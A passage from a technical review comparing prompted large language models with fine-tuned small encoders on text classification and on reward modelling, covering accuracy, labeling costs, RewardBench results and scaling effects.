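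Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, also found that prompting did better on one benchmark, IMDB film reviews. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.5 and GPT-4o scored 96.1, while the best of three encoders trained on 25,000 reviews scored 94.8. On three other benchmarks, the best encoder beat both models when they had no examples. With a few examples, Claude matched the best encoder on SST-2, the short film review task, at 94.4.

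Emotion is a harder case, and the evidence on it is more recent. Piccolo and colleagues tested models on ten social-media datasets in five languages, using the categories joy, sadness, anger and fear. The three best prompted systems were Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and a decision model that runs on GPT-6 Luna. They averaged about one point less than small encoders fine-tuned on each dataset's training texts. The data are compatible with a true gap of up to four or five points.

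On individual datasets, either approach could win by up to 22 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the German Universal Joy dataset, only 0.2% of the texts express fear, or about one text in the test set. Fear still counts for a quarter of the macro-F1, so whether a model labels that one text correctly can move the score by up to 25 points.

Prompting had a much larger advantage over small models that were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. When Piccolo and colleagues applied an encoder fine-tuned on one emotion dataset to the others, it scored 8 to 15 points below the best prompted systems. Fahs and colleagues' fine-tuned models lost 15 to 21 points on a second collection of news articles, whose annotators had defined bias differently. A developer who downloads a ready-made classifier should therefore compare it with a prompted large model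 on their own texts.

### Newer and larger prompted models

Among prompted models, being larger or newer helps, but not reliably. In the South Slavic study, GPT-3.5-Turbo had an average rank of 8.79, far behind GPT-4o at 2.36. GPT-5 was only slightly better than GPT-4o, at 2.29. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.3 to 4.8 points higher than the older GPT-4o on all four of Valdes Gonzalez's benchmarks.

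Lee and colleagues conclude from the Reddit comments that larger models do not consistently classify better. This is true with the generic names, where Sonnet did worse than the smaller Haiku. With specific names, the order in the table follows size and general ability almost exactly, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama up to Sonnet. Larger models may need a clear description of the task to classify better. Even then the gains are modest. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion one but led it by four or five points.

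Training a model for the task can matter more than its size, as it did with rerankers. Piccolo and colleagues compared two models built on the same 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base. The one trained to choose among options beat the one trained to follow general instructions by ten points.

GPT-6 Luna is the most recent general model in any of these studies. Šuppa and Kopčan tested its decision version on 45 test sets, and on 41 of them it and Jev either both matched the published method or both fell short of it. It also fell short on every test set where they attributed the shortfall to unstated rules. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so the results may understate what prompting can now achieve, particularly on tasks that depend on knowledge.

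### How many labels a small model needs

The training sets in these studies range from 240 to 560,000 texts, so together the studies give a rough idea of how many labeled texts a small model needs to outperform a prompted large one. None of them trained a small model on steadily more labeled texts until it overtook the large one.

| | Training texts | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompt without examples |
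|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to misinformation | 240 per claim | 62 | 57 |
| Order of events in news (TB-Dense) | 500 | 30.8 | 54.4 |
| Order of events in news (MATRES) | 500 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| Kind of implicit hate speech | 500 | 56.2 | 41.9 |
| Stance of a social media post | 500 | 69.8 | 60.7 |
| Purpose of an edit to a research paper | 500 | 75.1 | 66.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
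| Film reviews (SST-2) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |

The nature of the categories matters more than any fixed number of labels. An encoder can need only a few hundred labels to catch up with a prompted large model when the annotators followed their own rules, but it can still be behind with 25,000 when the categories are as plain as "positive" and "negative". In the emotion study, fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on the largest of the ten training sets, which had 24,802 texts. The other nine had between about 1,300 and 4,300.

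The rows with 500 labels make training look better than it usually is, because they cover only tasks on which prompting had fallen short. Šuppa and Kopčan also used between 376 and 1,000 more labels to choose among models, so training required roughly 900 to 1,500 labels in total.

A developer with that many labels can also use them to improve the prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan automated this as follows:

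1. A language model writes several versions of the question, and Jev answers each of them for 400 labelled texts.
2. For each version, the program fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which uses Jev's probabilities as its inputs. It learns, for example, that a 30% probability of "Incitement to Violence" usually means that the annotators chose that category.
3. The language model receives the best questions and the worst errors, and proposes 20 new questions. This happens four times.
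4. The program combines the best questions and keeps a combination only if it does at least one point better on separate labelled texts.

The median search cost $1.66 and took 11 minutes. Across 13 configurations, it closed a median of 72% of the gap between the plain prompt and the published method, while fine-tuning a small encoder on the same labels closed 59%. Without the task on which the encoder's training was unstable, the two approaches are equivalent to within two points. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model closed 97%. So having labels is not in itself a reason to train a small model.

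Small models can still be far more accurate than prompted large models when trained on as many labels as the database of terrorist attacks provides, but few developers have that many.

### When the saving pays for the labels

Small models are much cheaper to run. Valdes Gonzalez calculated the cost of classifying a million texts at prices from January 2026. The prompts contain no examples, and the encoder runs on a rented server with two processor cores.

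| | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Texts needed to recover the cost of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | $33 | $843 | $1,175 | 150,000 |
| SST-2 | $7 | $192 | $327 | 520,000 |
| AG News | $10 | $276 | $441 | 390,000 |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) | $11 | $463 | $752 | 220,000 |

The last column compares RoBERTa with Claude and assumes that an annotator earns $20 an hour and takes 30 seconds per text, so that 1,000 labels cost $167. The number of texts is

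n = C / (p − s),

where C is the cost of the labels, p the price of prompting per text and s the price of running the small model. It leaves out the developer's own time, and it assumes that 1,000 labels are enough for the small model to do the job.

An insurer with 100,000 letters a year, each about as long as a film review, would need about a year and a half to recover the $167 cost of the labels. Until then, prompting is cheaper. With a cheaper prompted model, recovering the cost would take longer. Jev's median price in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $50 per million texts. At that price, RoBERTa would save the insurer $17 per million letters, so recovering the $167 would take almost 10 million letters, or about a century.

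The small model's low price also depends on the server always being busy. At the same rates, keeping a server running all year costs about $1,670, whereas the insurer's prompts would cost less than $120. To get the low price, the insurer would have to classify letters in batches and switch the server off in between, which works for sorting an archive but not for a service that must answer immediately at any hour.

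Small models aren't always faster either. GPT-4o took a median of 0.34 seconds per IMDB review. RoBERTa took 0.62 because it ran on a rented server with no graphics processor. On the short SST-2 texts, though, RoBERTa took 0.13 seconds, GPT-4o 0.38 and Claude 1.39.

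## Judging which of two AI answers is better

UltraBERT leads the original BERT by about five points on GLUE, but by about fifteen at judging AI answers. In this task, a classifier picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and its choice is checked against human judgments or a reference solution. Developers call such a classifier a reward model because its scores serve as rewards in training language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers can also use a reward model without further training, to pick the best of, say, 16 answers to the same question.

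### From two scores to a probability

A reward model usually scores each answer separately. The network reads the prompt together with one answer, and a final layer turns the resulting vector into a single score, r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for the probability that answer A is the preferred one:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

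Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A is "six minutes" and scores 2.1, while answer B is "twenty minutes" and scores 0.9. The difference is 1.2, so the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.77. Scores of 102.1 and 100.9 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

The training examples are pairs in which someone has marked the better answer. The pairwise loss is

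L = −log P(preferred answer over rejected answer).

The loss is 0.26 if the annotator chose the six-minute answer and 1.46 if the annotator chose the other one. In the second case, training moves the scores much further, towards the opposite order. This is ordinary classification with two categories, except that the trained model can also rank any number of answers by their scores.

### Encoders on RewardBench

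RewardBench, a benchmark from 2024, measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. It has four sections. Chat covers ordinary requests, Chat Hard has answers with subtle flaws, Safety tests whether a model recognises when to refuse, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned all their encoders on the same 135,981 pairs with the pairwise loss and tried the same settings for each. They cut every input to 1,024 tokens. The table gives the average over the four sections.

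| | Year | Longest input, in tokens | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 512 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 512 | 63.2 | 68.5 |
| MosaicBERT | 2023 | 512 | 62.5 | |
| NomicBERT | 2024 | 2,048 | 64.1 | |
| GTE-en-MLM | 2024 | 8,192 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| ModernBERT | 2024 | 8,192 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | 4,096 | | 57.6 |
| Ettin | 2025 | 8,192 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
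| LFM2.5-Encoder | 2026 | 8,192 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | 32,768 | 73.0 | 78.8 |

The newest model beats the oldest by 13.6 points at the smaller size and 16.2 at the larger. The larger version also outscores the smaller one in every family except GTE-en-MLM, usually by three to six points. But newer models don't always score higher here either. NeoBERT scores below BERT-base, and the larger LFM2.5-Encoder only ties with RoBERTa-large, which is seven years older.

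The table also lacks DeBERTaV3, for which Park and colleagues give only the average over five benchmarks that include RewardBench. DeBERTaV3-large trails UltraBERT by 0.4 points on that average, or 2 points in total. If it trailed by ten points on RewardBench, as RoBERTa-large does, it would have to lead by about eight points in total on the other four. That is unlikely, since it leads by only 0.4 on GLUE. An encoder from 2021 therefore probably comes fairly close to the best one from 2026 on this task too.

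### Tiny Reward Models

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) got much higher scores from ModernBERT by training a separate model for each kind of question. The table combines Chat and Chat Hard into one category.

| Accuracy | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| ModernBERT-large, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
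| ModernBERT-base, three specialists | 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 reward model | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | undisclosed | 93.0% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 86.4% |
| Older DeBERTaV3 reward model | 400 million | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% | 64.9% |

The large specialist matched a model 175 times its size on reasoning. Pan trained it to fill in a blank, as in pretraining. The input contained an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", the two answers, numbered 0 and 1, and a final sentence with a blank for the number of the better answer. In early tests this worked better than a classification layer. Pan also froze some of the lower layers and, for the reasoning specialists, used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the parameter vectors separately.

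These results are less favourable to small models than they look. Pan's models were given both answers at once and could compare them, whereas the official test has a reward model score each answer alone. The method also produces no separate score for each answer, which the usual way of training language models requires. And a developer has to know the kind of question in advance to choose the right specialist.

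Chat was the weakest category. An extra round of training on conversations raised the large specialist's score from 78.8% to 83.9%, still well below the 70-billion-parameter model's. Pan suggests that large language models have an advantage here because their makers have already trained them on conversations, and that good public data on chat preferences are scarce.

The single model trained on everything scored 76.7% on reasoning, nearly the same as ModernBERT-large in Park and colleagues' experiment (77.0%). Specialising therefore added about 14 points without a newer or larger model. Pan did not test the gap-filling format, the frozen layers and DoRA separately, so it is unclear which of them contributed. The older DeBERTaV3 reward model's low score is weak evidence about its design, because its developers trained it on different preference data.

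### Reward models with billions of parameters

Under the official rules, larger models score much higher. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports 92.5 on RewardBench for a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters trained on 80,000 pairs. That is 13.7 points above the larger UltraBERT, whose training set included a later, decontaminated version of the same pairs. The decontamination suggests that the original pairs overlapped with the test, so the gap may be somewhat too large. With better-filtered data, the scores rose to 95.5 for the 8B model and 96.8 for one with 27 billion parameters. The developers leave open whether such scores reflect overfitting to the benchmark.

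RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. The model has to pick the best of four answers, so random guessing gets 25%, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users.

| | Parameters | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 | 4 billion | 75.5 |
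| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1 |
| First Skywork-Reward, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 73.1 |
| Malik and colleagues' model, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 72.8 |
| Malik and colleagues' model, built on Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | undisclosed | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | undisclosed | 76.5 |

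The three Qwen3 models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gain about 5 points per doubling in size up to 4 billion parameters, and about 3 points from 4 to 8 billion. Malik and colleagues' two models, which are much larger, differ by only about 1 point per doubling. Better preference data helped more than doubling the size. The first Skywork model and its successor share the same 8-billion-parameter base, but the successor, trained on 26 million pairs, scores 11 points higher. The successor also scores 6 points higher than the version built on Qwen3, a newer model of the same size.

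All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's largest models may do better when prompted. Prompting a small model is less promising. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) introduces a new way to prompt small models, but the trained Skywork models still scored higher. The paper recommends that developers use a trained reward model if a suitable one exists.

A reward model with a higher benchmark score is not always more useful. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers, the models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how good their picks were. But when they used 17 of the reward models to train a language model, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different line of models than the one being trained.

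### More room for improvement

Size and recency seem to matter so much in judging AI answers partly because encoders are far from a perfect score on this task. On GLUE, the better encoders already score around 90, which leaves less room for improvement. The fairest way to compare gains across the two is by the share of the remaining gap to 100 that a better model closes.

| | GLUE: gain | Share of distance removed | RewardBench: gain | Share of distance removed |
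|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base to UltraBERT, 150M | 4.8 | 31% | 13.6 | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large to ModernBERT-large | 1.5 | 14% | 4.3 | 14% |
| Ettin, 150M to 400M | 1.9 | 17% | 6.4 | 22% |
| RoBERTa-large to UltraBERT, 380M | 2.1 | 19% | 10.3 | 33% |

In the first two rows, the advantage that looked three times as large on RewardBench is about the same on both benchmarks. In the last row, it is still much larger on RewardBench, so room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference.

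### Knowledge, mathematics and code

Size may also help because judging answers, like spotting false statements, often takes knowledge that the training examples don't supply. In the best test of this explanation, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as labels.

On questions with a correct answer, the smallest model did not improve on any of six tests as training went on. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72B model improved on all six. But all three sizes got better at spotting answers that contained deliberate errors or missed the point. On tests of people's or GPT-4's preferences, no model improved steadily, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

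The researchers also fine-tuned the original 7B and 72B models directly on about 800,000 preference pairs and got a similar result. These scores are adjusted for differences in style, such as length.

| Accuracy | 7B | 72B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 87.8% | 11.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11.1 |
| Program code (MBPP-Plus) | 75.1% | 82.3% | 7.2 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 57.3% | 62.5% | 5.2 |
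| Subtly flawed answers (Chat Hard) | 81.5% | 84.2% | 2.7 |
| Users' preferences | 66.2% | 68.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4's preferences | 78.7% | 79.3% | 0.6 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 79.0% | 79.4% | 0.4 |

Model size helped most when the better answer was the correct one, although the two mathematics tests gave conflicting results. It helped little in predicting which answer people would like more, perhaps because people disagree about what makes an answer good. Larger models also relied less on superficial signs such as length, as did models trained on more data. Early in training, one model was right on 82% of pairs in which readers had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one.

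A base model's existing abilities can matter more than its size. Qwen 2.5 models are strong at mathematics, and among Malik and colleagues' own reward models, those built on the 7-billion-parameter version judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

If knowledge is what small models lack, supplying the correct answer should remove their disadvantage. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 210-million-parameter encoder to decide whether a single answer was correct, given the question and a reference answer. A language model, Nemotron-Super, supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with 97.5% of those they checked. The encoder matched the labels on 98.5% of answers to MMLU's knowledge questions and 93.7% of answers to a set of mathematics problems. A prompted Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters matched 98.6%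 and 93.6%. Leaving out the question barely changed the encoder's results on multiple-choice and mathematics problems, so the encoder was mostly comparing the answer with the reference. These results fit the explanation that small models lack knowledge but don't prove it, because the encoder was trained on about a million examples of this task and Qwen3 was given none.

Training on code and mathematics may also explain much of the advantage of newer encoders. ModernBERT-base leads RoBERTa-base by 13.6 points on the Reasoning section of RewardBench, by 3.5 on Chat Hard and by 2.1 on Safety, and the two tie on Chat. Reasoning accounts for about 70% of the newer model's lead. About a fifth of UltraBERT's training text is code or mathematics, and Ettin's also includes code. NeoBERT, which was trained on web pages, scores 60.9 on Reasoning, compared with 81.6 for the larger Ettin. Nobody has tested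 this explanation by training the same encoder with and without code.

### Long answers

BERT and RoBERTa accept only 512 tokens, half of what Park and colleagues allowed, and a prompt and its answers can be longer than that. If the decisive error comes near the end of a long answer, these models never receive it. Newer encoders accept longer inputs, and Stammbach's experiments with court opinions showed how much that can matter.

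But a longer input limit is not enough to give a model a large lead over RoBERTa. NomicBERT, GTE-en-MLM and NeoBERT all accept more than 1,024 tokens, and none of them beats the RoBERTa of similar size by more than a point. The input limit also can't explain why the larger version of a model beats the smaller one, since both have the same limit. Fine-tuning ModernBERT again with inputs cut to 512 tokens would show how much of its lead over RoBERTa comes from reading more of each answer, but Park and colleagues did not report such a test.
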